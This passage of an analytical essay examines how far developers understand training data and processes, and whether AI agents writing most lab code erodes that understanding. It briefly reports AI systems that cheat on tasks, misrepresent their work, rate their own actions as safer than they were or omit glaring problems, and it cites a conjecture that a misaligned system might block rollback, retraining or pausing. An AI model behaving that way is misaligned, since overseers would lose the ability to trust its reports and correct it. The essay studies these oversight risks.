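Large models' judgments also differ from people's. In *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), one expert scored how relevant training documents were to 98 chatbot conversations, on a scale from 0 to 3, and GPT-4o then did the same. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, where 1 would mean complete agreement on the order. GPT-4o also gave slightly lower scores, averaging 1.73 for the top document in each conversation, compared with the expert's 1.90.

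An error rate that hardly matters for common kinds of text can make the labels for rare kinds nearly useless. A classifier might catch 90 per cent of the documents it should flag and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others. If a fifth of the corpus is advertising, about 96 per cent of the documents flagged as advertising are labelled correctly. If only one document in 10,000 contains instructions for making a weapon, then in a corpus of 3 billion documents the classifier finds 270,000 of the 300,000 it should, but also flags about 30 million others. Fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged documents contain such instructions.

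Even so, such labels help people choose which documents to read. With these invented figures, a reader would have to read about 30,000 random documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one set of instructions, but only about 335 from the flagged pile.

The labels show how many documents a program put in each category, and checking a sample by hand shows roughly how far to trust those counts. Someone who reads only the labels still doesn't know what the documents say, and has no count for kinds of text that nobody thought to make a category for. The number sequences that made GPT-4o hostile, for example, would presumably have been labeled "numbers" and "harmless".

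### Matching an answer to its training text

Developers can sample, search and label the data to find out what is in it, but to learn what caused a particular answer, they have to start from that answer. The tool OLMoTrace takes an answer from an OLMo 2 model and searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data, which takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

It is fast because its developers prepared an index in advance. They sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, as in a dictionary. The software then handles each answer as follows:

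1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain unusual words. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
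4. It merges stretches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Here the query is the user's request together with the answer.

In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem in combinatorics. One line of its solution calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found that line word for word in the post-training data. The model may have remembered the line, or it may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples. The match doesn't show which, because a correct calculation would look the same either way.

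Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. A model may have learned a fact from a hundred documents that state it in other words, and deleting the one document that matches might change nothing. A document that did influence the output may not match it at all. When the model trained on insecure code suggested hiring a hitman, a search for matching text would have turned up something like crime fiction, not the 6,000 coding examples.

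Small changes can hide the source even of copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets of more than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match.

### Estimating the effect of one document

An influence function estimates how a model would differ if developers had trained it without one document, and it doesn't require retraining the model. Koh and Liang adapted the idea from statistics to neural networks in 2017.

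Suppose that one document had counted slightly more in training, by an amount ε. The loss on a particular output would then have changed by approximately

−ε · *g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

- *g*(document) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It has one number for each of the model's weights, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
- *g*(output) is the same for the output that the developer wants to explain.
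- *H*, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data holds the weights in place.

In a model with a single weight, *g*(document), *g*(output) and *H* are ordinary numbers. If they are 3, 2 and 6, the extra emphasis moves the weight by −3ε/6, or −0.5ε. The loss on the output then changes by 2 × −0.5ε, or −ε, so the document makes the output more likely. Removing the document from a training set of 1,000 corresponds to an ε of −1/1,000, which would raise the loss by 0.001. If the two gradients had opposite signs, the document would have made the output less likely.

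The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is usually false for language models, and that the standard corrections change what the formula estimates.

The other problem is size. For a model with 7 billion weights, every gradient has 7 billion numbers and the Hessian has 49 billion billion. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that nobody can store a full gradient for every document at this scale, so researchers compress the gradients. They also simplify the Hessian or, in the crudest methods, ignore it and just compare gradients. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. EK-FAC refines K-FAC.

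With these shortcuts, cost is no longer the main obstacle. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran compressed EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion weights using four chips. With a 7-billion-weight model, the method processed about 84 sequences of 512 tokens each per second. At that rate, the four chips would take more than four years to process Olmo 3's corpus, but 1,024 chips could do it in about six days if they shared the work perfectly. A large laboratory could afford that, but it would be worth paying for only if the laboratory trusted the results.

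### How well the estimates match retraining

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested the accuracy of these methods. They trained three models on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
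|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| AdamW-influence, compressed | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AdamW-influence, uncompressed | 0.85 | ran out of memory | ran out of memory |

AdamW-influence follows the updates that the training software made, instead of assuming that training ended at a minimum. It did better on all three models, but each training run had only 16 updates. The largest K2-Horizon model was still training after 199,000 updates, and small errors could add up over a run of that length.

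In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate each training example's influence exactly by working backwards through every update. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B repeatedly, each time without a random 1 per cent of the examples, and their predictions of the loss correlated at 0.97 with the actual loss. EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Their method became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent. It also takes three to five times as much computing as the training run, and developers have to repeat it for every output they want to explain.

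These experiments measure small changes in loss. A developer is more likely to want to know where a model learned some fact or habit, and the evidence that influence scores can show this is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that had a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. For cases that only the full model got right, they checked whether the influence scores identified the removed sentences. For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the pattern. For sentences with words like "himself", the best figure for their largest model was 30 per cent, while BM25, which only compares words, scored 100 per cent.

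For facts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten results mentioned both halves, such as Paris and France, though most of the others were still related to the fact. With K-FAC and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten mentioned only one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Tracing is also difficult because a fact may have no single source. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both halves of one of these facts, along with many that named only one half, and trained a new model on the remaining text. The new model lost only 261 of the facts. The filter may have missed some sentences, and because the test was multiple choice, the new model could have answered partly by elimination. But it may also have pieced together some answers from text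 that never stated them, in which case no single document was the source.

Repetition also makes some attribution methods less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10 per cent of its top 50 were right. EK-FAC's accuracy fell from 70 to 45 per cent. BM25 again did well, because the invented names were easy to match.

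Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. Once the model has learned a fact, it confidently predicts the words that state it. At 99 per cent, the factor is 0.01, so the most important words in the document contribute little to the gradient. They switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also helped on an older benchmark that tests the rankings by retraining. So some of the inaccuracy comes from details of the method that researchers can improve.

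Even an imperfect ranking can be useful. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false statements in training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. For each method, it then removed the ten examples ranked highest for each name and retrained the model. The model repeated the falsehoods less often after removals based on influence than after removals based on simpler methods.

### Which questions these tools can answer

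Developers can learn most of what they want to know about the common contents of a corpus by sampling it. One person who reads 400 random documents can estimate the share of advertising to within about five percentage points, whether the corpus has a million documents or 10 billion. To find something rare, she needs an exact phrase to search for or a good classifier to narrow down the reading. Premise 1 of the "nothing new" reply therefore gets only weak support from the fact that nobody has read the corpus.

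Developers find it harder to establish which training data caused a model's behavior. OLMoTrace and influence functions can identify examples that may have contributed, but to confirm that one did, developers still have to remove it and retrain the model, which is rarely practical for a large model.

These tools don't help much with faults that nobody suspects. Developers need a phrase to search for, a category for a classifier to detect, or an output that somebody found odd to trace with an influence function. OpenAI, for example, started counting its models' mentions of goblins only because a researcher had already noticed them.

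## What happens to this understanding when AI systems write the code and run the experiments

Developers gained much of their process understanding by writing the code, comparing small runs and reading samples of the data themselves. AI systems now do a large part of this work at the leading companies. This could mean that nobody reads the code, nobody remembers the reason for a choice, or nobody could do the work without AI.

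Any of these losses can happen without the others. An engineer may know exactly why her team wanted a program she never read, or be able to write a program again after forgetting the reasons for her choices. The evidence for the three also differs. Researchers have counted how often people review code in open-source projects and have tested what programmers learn in an hour with an AI assistant, but the claim that people are forgetting the reasons for their choices is so far only an inference.

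### How much of the work AI systems do

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at 80 per cent. They also cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said that AI generates 75 per cent of Google's new code and that engineers approve it.

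These figures don't show who made the decisions. Lines count as AI-written whether a person specified the program in detail or just asked for something that makes training faster.

Anthropic rates Claude's role in its research as a whole on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, up from about 1 per cent early in the year, and at least "collaborates" on over 90 per cent. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the result.

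*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports a different measure from OpenAI, which claims that its agents do three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. That ratio doesn't show whether the agents or the researchers chose what to work on.

All of these figures come from companies that sell AI systems for this kind of work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, call the companies' voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven. They also list weaknesses that the headline numbers do not reflect. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

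Neither company publishes a measure of what its staff understand. The closest measure is how often people have to intervene in an agent's work, but they may intervene because they read the code and found a mistake, or only because they saw that the program crashed.

### Who still reads the code

Some researchers say they now read little of the code. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that researchers are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of work that models drive. He adds that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues quote this remark, along with comments from an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon. Roon says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced, and thinks that people were still reading the code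 one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

These are only three people, and no published survey shows how typical they are. Selsam is also arguing that AI is very dangerous, though his claims about it are measured. He says that models have sped up coding dramatically, but that designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments, deciding what to scale up and waiting for large runs still hold research back. Someone who doesn't read a program may also still know what it does because they specified and tested it.

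Bodkin and colleagues looked for a measurable sign of the same change in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. In such projects, a programmer usually submits a change to the code as a pull request, which other people can review before it becomes part of the program. The researchers counted reviews and comments made within eight weeks, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

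They treated a pull request as AI-assisted if it carried a trace such as a coding agent's signature. About 17 per cent of pull requests did by the second quarter of 2026. They put 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter into a separate group, with or without signs of AI.

| Merged changes | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | June 2026 |
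|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People therefore still reviewed most ordinary changes, but commented much less per line. Meanwhile, the median amount of code submitted by 337 regular contributors rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700. The high-volume accounts' share of merged changes rose from 5 per cent to 15 per cent.

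The differences in review rates are weaker evidence than they look. The gap between changes made with and without AI disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more regular contributors, so it may depend on which projects use AI heavily. Much of the fall in the review rate for high-volume accounts comes from newer projects. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, people still reviewed 44 per cent of those accounts' changes in June 2026.

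Comments per line fell in the long-running projects too, but most of the fall is due to longer changes. The monthly figures that Bodkin and colleagues publish imply that reviewed changes with no detected AI use grew from an average of 366 lines to 603, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. A reviewer who makes as many comments on a longer change has probably looked less closely at each line, unless the extra lines are routine. Some of them must be, because the count includes automatically generated files and code copied from other projects.

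It is also hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI. Many AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex command-line program in its default settings, leave no trace, so the group with no detected AI use contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. Programmers already had chatbots and code completion in early 2024. The comment rate for changes with no trace of AI had already fallen by more than 25 per cent by October 2025, in a quarter when only about 3 per cent of submitted changes had such a trace.

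Comments are at best an indirect sign of understanding. Someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, or an AI reviewer may have caught the obvious mistakes first. Bodkin and colleagues warn that neither a falling nor a steady number of comments proves how well people understand the code. They have shown that people write fewer comments per line of public code. It is an inference that people understand less of that code, and a further inference that the same is true of private code at OpenAI or Anthropic.

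### Who remembers the reasons

The same paper uses an invented case, which Claude drafted and the researchers edited, to illustrate how a team can know the reasons for its design and still be wrong about its code. A program tries many training settings, gives each model a combined score and passes the highest-scoring model on to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70 per cent of the program. The team lead can explain that he wanted one combined score because separate pass marks had held up too many experiments. But he wrongly says that the program leaves out runs that stop early. It fills in their missing results with the median of the other runs, so a run that failed halfway could win.

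The reverse loss, where the code is available but nobody knows why it was written that way, is the least studied of the three. FineWeb's developers could explain why they left out a punctuation rule, because they had seen how much text it removed. If an agent runs the comparisons and reports only the best option, the person who approves that option may never learn which alternatives came close.

Known working practices make this plausible. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a list of steps of AI adoption. He placed Anthropic on the third step, where automatic checks review the agents' work and people deal only with exceptions. He said it was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Bodkin and colleagues found nothing in these steps that requires documentation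 people can understand. They add that no leading laboratory publishes figures on its documentation or on how well it matches the code.

But automation could also preserve reasons that used to be lost. A researcher who picks a setting by trial and error may write nothing down, so her reasons are lost when she leaves the company. An agent leaves a transcript of what it was asked, what it tried and what it reported, which anyone with access can search a year later. How much the transcript helps depends on whether the agent's report was accurate and whether anyone reads it. A company could test how much it helps by asking staff why they approved a choice several months earlier and comparing their answers with the transcript. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would include similar questions, but no laboratory has tried them yet.

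### Who could do the work unaided

The best experimental evidence concerns how people acquire a skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, two researchers with ties to Anthropic, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing.

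Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, that tested their understanding of the library's concepts and their ability to read and find errors in code that used it.

The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had more practice at this because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with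 one for those with AI.

The group with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

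| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
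| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those with no AI, so using AI doesn't have to reduce learning. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable programmers to begin with. Only the last group, which had two members, did clearly better than people without AI.

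The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants were told to work as fast as possible with a library they did not need to know for their jobs. It therefore shows that people can learn less from a task when they complete it with AI, but not that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with coding agents, which require less of the user than a chat assistant does, but they did not test any.

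Their pilot studies are less formal evidence of how attached programmers have become to these tools. In the first, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. When the researchers repeated the study with an explicit warning, about a quarter still did. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to get a group that worked without AI.

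Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of users practise in a different style from earlier ones, which is consistent with the newer users practising with AI. Its tests rule out two other explanations, but it does not claim to show that AI caused the change.

The claim that developers at AI companies are losing ability is therefore still an inference, supported by Selsam's testimony and an experiment on other programmers. Chan, Winter and colleagues also describe the loss as a possibility. It would matter most in debugging, because GPT-6 still can't do all of that work and Shen and Tamkin's participants who used AI were weakest at it.

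### What AI systems help people find out

The same automation has helped developers learn things they would probably have missed otherwise. Codex helped OpenAI's staff compare training outputs and find the reward that favoured goblins. An automatic scanner found past runs in which OpenAI's graders had read the model's reasoning by mistake. Amazon's coding agent runs checks on training software and investigates the failures. The Qwen Team labelled over 30 trillion tokens of text, which no group of people could have done by hand. A search by language models found that a leading reward model favoured triple spaces.

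In each case, people learned more about the data, the rewards or the code. Despite his worries, Selsam expects more such cases. He notes in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that current models can try a very wide range of approaches at small scale and analyse huge amounts of data.

People also ask AI to explain things. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants asked the assistant for explanations 79 times and for code 51 times. Of the 25 participants whose sessions were recorded, 21 asked for at least one explanation. Engineers can do the same with an unfamiliar codebase, and may understand parts of it that they would never have had time to read.

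The published accounts of these tools describe the faults the tools found but don't test what the staff understood afterwards. Shen and Tamkin's quiz measured understanding, and people with an AI assistant scored lower on average. But the quiz covered a small task that anyone could also learn without an assistant, so it can't show whether an AI guide helps an engineer understand more of a million-line codebase.

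How much developers understand depends largely on whether they can check what the AI system tells them. Many faults are hard to find but easy to confirm. If a scanner flags a run, an engineer can open the grader's input and see the reasoning text there. If an agent identifies a line of code as the cause of a fault, she can change the line and rerun the program. Either check teaches her something new, and it matters little that software found the fault first.

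Other claims are harder to confirm. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. A team can get good results by following these predictions without learning why one idea was better than another. To check an agent's account of why an ambiguous experiment failed, a researcher may have to repeat most of the analysis. If she has a second agent check it instead, she still hasn't looked at the experiment herself. Selsam thinks this kind of reliance is already common. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he says that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

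## Does existing ignorance mean there is little left to lose?

A defender of the "nothing new" reply could accept Selsam's account of his colleagues and still not worry. They could argue that people at OpenAI had never read all the training data or known everything their reward models rewarded, so it shouldn't matter if they stop reading the code as well.

No one appears to have published the full argument, with all three premises and the conclusion that automation adds little risk. Some people hold similar views, though mostly for different reasons.

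### The nearest published views

One such view is that AI in research is a mundane extension of existing software tools. Toner and colleagues recorded it at their July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* similarly describes specialised tools that take over routine tasks and that researchers combine into automated workflows.

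This view is reassuring because it leaves people in charge. Toner and colleagues sketch two such futures. In one, AI speeds up coding and experiments, but tasks it can't do, such as devising whole new research programmes, hold back everything else. In the other, researchers keep finding that progress needs new contributions that AI can't yet make. People stay closely involved in both, and would presumably go on learning how their models are made. The "nothing new" reply implies that people would lose little understanding even if they were hardly involved, so it doesn't depend on such a forecast.

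Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, comes closer to premise 3. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he suggests that a company claiming to have self-improving AI might only have a language model that proposes many small changes, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning a search for good training settings. Developers already choose much of a training recipe that way, so they might lose little insight by automating the search. But Narayanan calls understanding essential to science, warns against using AI agents as black boxes, and predicts new jobs for people who work out what humans can learn from AI-generated solutions.

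People who doubt that change will be sudden don't necessarily think there is little understanding left to lose. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One scientist at a leading AI company expected automation to arrive gradually, but also said it would be a major milestone "if we can't understand how the model works at all". Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may be more worried than the rest.

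### Which questions developers can't answer

Premise 1 is that process understanding is already very partial. The five questions show where the gaps are:

| Question | Developers can usually find out | Developers usually can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| What is in it? | The sources and common contents of the data; what a given piece of code does | Rare contents that nobody suspects; everything a reward model rewards |
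| Why was it chosen? | Which options they compared and which did best | Why the best one works |
| What will it do? | The loss and many test scores | The model's habits and values |
| What caused a given behaviour? | A fault in the code, and sometimes a faulty reward | Which training text was responsible |
| Can it be repaired? | The code, the data and the rewards for the next run | The finished weights, without side effects or retraining |

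Premise 1 is true of the right-hand column, and those gaps are serious. Most concern what a network learned, such as what a reward model rewards or how a million documents changed the weights. Developers know much more about what people decided. FineWeb's developers can't explain everything their educational filter responds to, but they know why they set the cut-off at 3 and what happened at other values.

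"Very partial" is therefore a fair description of developers' overall understanding, but that understanding is uneven. This matters for premise 3 because AI systems that take over development also take over the decisions.

### Why the record so far is reassuring

Premise 2, that AI development has been tolerably safe despite these gaps, is open to dispute. The New York Times reported mental health crises among ChatGPT users, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models the companies had not released. Even if the premise is true, it helps the defender only if the reason for the good record will still hold when AI systems do most of the work.

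Past mistakes likely did little harm in part because the models had limited capability. Redwood Research thought this was partly why Anthropic's errors with reasoning text did little direct harm, since the models were not very dangerous. Developers could also undo their mistakes. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, and the model did not interfere. Developers can now go back to an earlier model, retrain or pause, but Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that a misaligned system far more capable than people might prevent all three. This is conjecture, because nobody has seen such a system, but anyone who assumes that the record with weaker models applies to stronger ones is also relying on conjecture.

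The understanding people did have also helped. OpenAI's staff could trace the goblins because they kept separate reward signals and knew what each was for. The builders of the Dolma corpus fixed their deduplication before release because they examined its output. These cases weaken the reply because they suggest that the good record depended partly on the kind of knowledge that automation might remove. But there are only a few such cases, and developers are more likely to publish their successes than their failures.

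Luck is hard to rule out. If developers had released 30 major models without a disaster, that record would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of nearly 10 per cent per release. The calculation is the same as for clean samples from a dataset. It assumes that every release was equally risky, but later models can do more and so may be riskier.

The record can't show how much each of these reasons contributed. It would support the reply only if it showed that process understanding made little difference to safety. The defender's best example is the averaging error in popular training libraries, which went uncorrected for years with no known disaster following. But that error was mild, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with a more dangerous fault.

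### What an examiner could fairly ask

Premise 3 is that automation removes only understanding that developers already lack. The main objection is that developers often don't know what is in the data or what effects it will have, but they do know why they made their choices, what they changed and who is responsible for what. They learn these things by doing the work, so they may stop learning them when AI systems do it instead.

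Bodkin and colleagues had to draw almost exactly this line when they designed their comprehension audit, because an exam that nobody could pass would be useless. They set three levels of understanding:

| Level | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the process, including why the team made changes and what trade-offs it considered |
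| Familiarity | Key findings; the analysis of results, including failures and anomalies |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

Hardly anyone in the industry has knowledge at the lowest level, so automation can take little of it away. The top level covers what a competent team knows about its own work. People would lose this knowledge if they approved results without following how the AI system got them.

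The audit is designed to detect that loss. The meeting might last 90 minutes and be called at too short notice for contributors to cram. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers, and they must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. Examiners look for evidence that the work was understood when the team approved it. If a responsible person has left the company, those who build on her work must show within a set time that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest this could be two months for important systems.

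This last rule shows what is different about work by AI agents. When an engineer leaves, her successor usually takes over a program that a person once understood, but if agents wrote the program and nobody studied it, the successor has to be the first person to understand it.

A case from Toner and colleagues' workshop shows how quickly this could happen. An employee of a leading AI company was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Someone who builds an environment by hand has to decide what its grader will receive, but someone who generates a thousand knows this only if he specified it or checked. Anthropic's errors with reasoning text involved this kind of detail, although they occurred in a much less automated process.

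The objection has limits. Bodkin and colleagues say that the two higher levels are well established in research led by people, but they offer no survey of what teams know. Automation also doesn't remove all of the top level at once, since a researcher who no longer reads code may still know why she ordered an experiment. The word "only" in premise 3 is therefore wrong, but nobody has measured how much understanding developers have lost.

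A laboratory could measure existing ignorance with a modest number of audits. If a quarter of its projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, it would need 90 audits for the same chance.

### If tests find the faults

The defender can answer that engineers mostly find faults with tests and tools, so keeping the code correct never depended on understanding it. For instance, Amazon's comparisons with a trusted reference revealed most of the silent faults without requiring anyone to understand the whole program.

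But someone has to know what counts as correct. If an agent misreads the design of a new kind of layer and writes both the layer and the reference implementation used to test it, the test will pass because both contain the same mistake. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension debt*, describes the general problem as a growing gap between the code that exists and the code that any person understands. He argues that this gap creates false confidence because the code looks tidy and passes its tests. This is an engineer's opinion rather than a measurement, but the flattering version of GPT-4o also had good test results.

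The defender is right that people don't need to read most of the code, but they need to know what it is supposed to do, well enough to judge whether the tests would catch a mistake.

### If AI systems do the reading

A better answer is that automation could increase understanding. AI systems could read an entire pretraining corpus and report what they find. Chan and colleagues add that a company can monitor AI agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that new data scientists give Claude Code their team's entire codebase and have it explain how the parts depend on each other. In the same report, security engineers solve problems about three times as fast when Claude helps trace them through the code.

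The agents would also produce much more to read. Lermen imagines 10,000 of them, each generating about 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day together. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, so the agents would produce about 10,000 times as much as those people could read. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, the ratio will reach about a million within four years.

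The defender can also answer this by pointing out that nobody has read the Qwen3 corpus either, and that at that rate the agents would take five or six weeks to produce as much text. Most of their text would presumably be failed attempts and routine edits that a summary could safely leave out. But an agent's log, unlike a web page in the corpus, may record a decision that affects how the model is trained, such as dropping an experiment or filling in a missing result. A summary at 10,000 to 1 would reduce a 90,000-word book to nine words, so its value depends almost entirely on whether the AI system that writes it recognises which decisions matter.

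The evidence on whether AI review can replace human understanding is mixed. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, sometimes failed to mention glaring problems but identified them immediately when users asked. An AI reader may therefore be most useful to someone who already knows what to ask. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate.

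Even so, the defender's strongest point is that AI readers could plausibly give developers a much better idea of what is in their data, which is what they now understand least. But this changes the argument from saying that people have little understanding to lose to saying that they will gain more than they lose. Someone would have to compare the gains, which would mostly be in knowledge of contents, with the losses in knowledge of reasons and implementation. Chan and colleagues also note that researchers might spend the time they save on making AI more capable instead of overseeing it.

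### If no one person ever knew it all

Large organisations have always relied on knowledge that no one person has. The web essay *A Term Getting Named in Real Time* describes this as the sceptical view of AI-written code. Companies have long run software that came from departed contractors or acquired firms and that no remaining employee fully understands.

Bodkin and colleagues accept part of this, so they examine a team together and let different people answer different questions. But when knowledge is divided among colleagues, there is still someone to ask about each part. The sceptical view is more convincing for old software whose authors have left, because there is nobody to ask. A company can usually trust such software to some extent because it has worked for years, but it has no such experience with training code that an agent wrote last week for a new kind of model.

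Good documentation would help, but it wouldn't replace the missing colleague. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball imagines a car that teaches itself to fly. Every component has detailed specifications, but no human wrote them. An engineer could learn how the car works by studying them, as she could with AI-written training code. Whether she does depends on her employer giving her the time.

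No individual needs to know the whole training process, and a company can tolerate some code that nobody currently understands. It does not follow that the company could manage if nobody understood most of its new code.

### The same kind of ignorance can bring more risk

The defender might instead claim that automation adds no new kind of ignorance. This has some merit, since developers already relied on code they had never read, text no human had written and choices whose reasons nobody had recorded. But it is a weaker claim than the original, which was about risk.

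A familiar kind of ignorance can become more dangerous as it grows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Suppose that people used to understand 80 per cent of the new code and still do. The amount that nobody understands is then eight times as large, and so is the number of harmful faults in it, if each line is as likely as before to contain one. To keep that number constant, people would have to understand 97.5 per cent of the new code, or the AI systems would have to make one eighth as many harmful mistakes per line.

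A new kind of ignorance can also be harmless. Programmers who stopped writing assembly lost knowledge of the machine, but the loss rarely mattered because compilers are reliable.

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. This gap can widen even if people understand as much as they did before, because AI systems produce more work to check, or because each decision matters more when the next model may be a bigger step up in capability. It can also narrow if AI systems make fewer errors than people or help find errors. Anyone who argues that automation adds no new risk would have to show that the gap will not widen, and evidence that developers understood little in the past is not enough to show that.

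## Do existing gaps make automation more dangerous?

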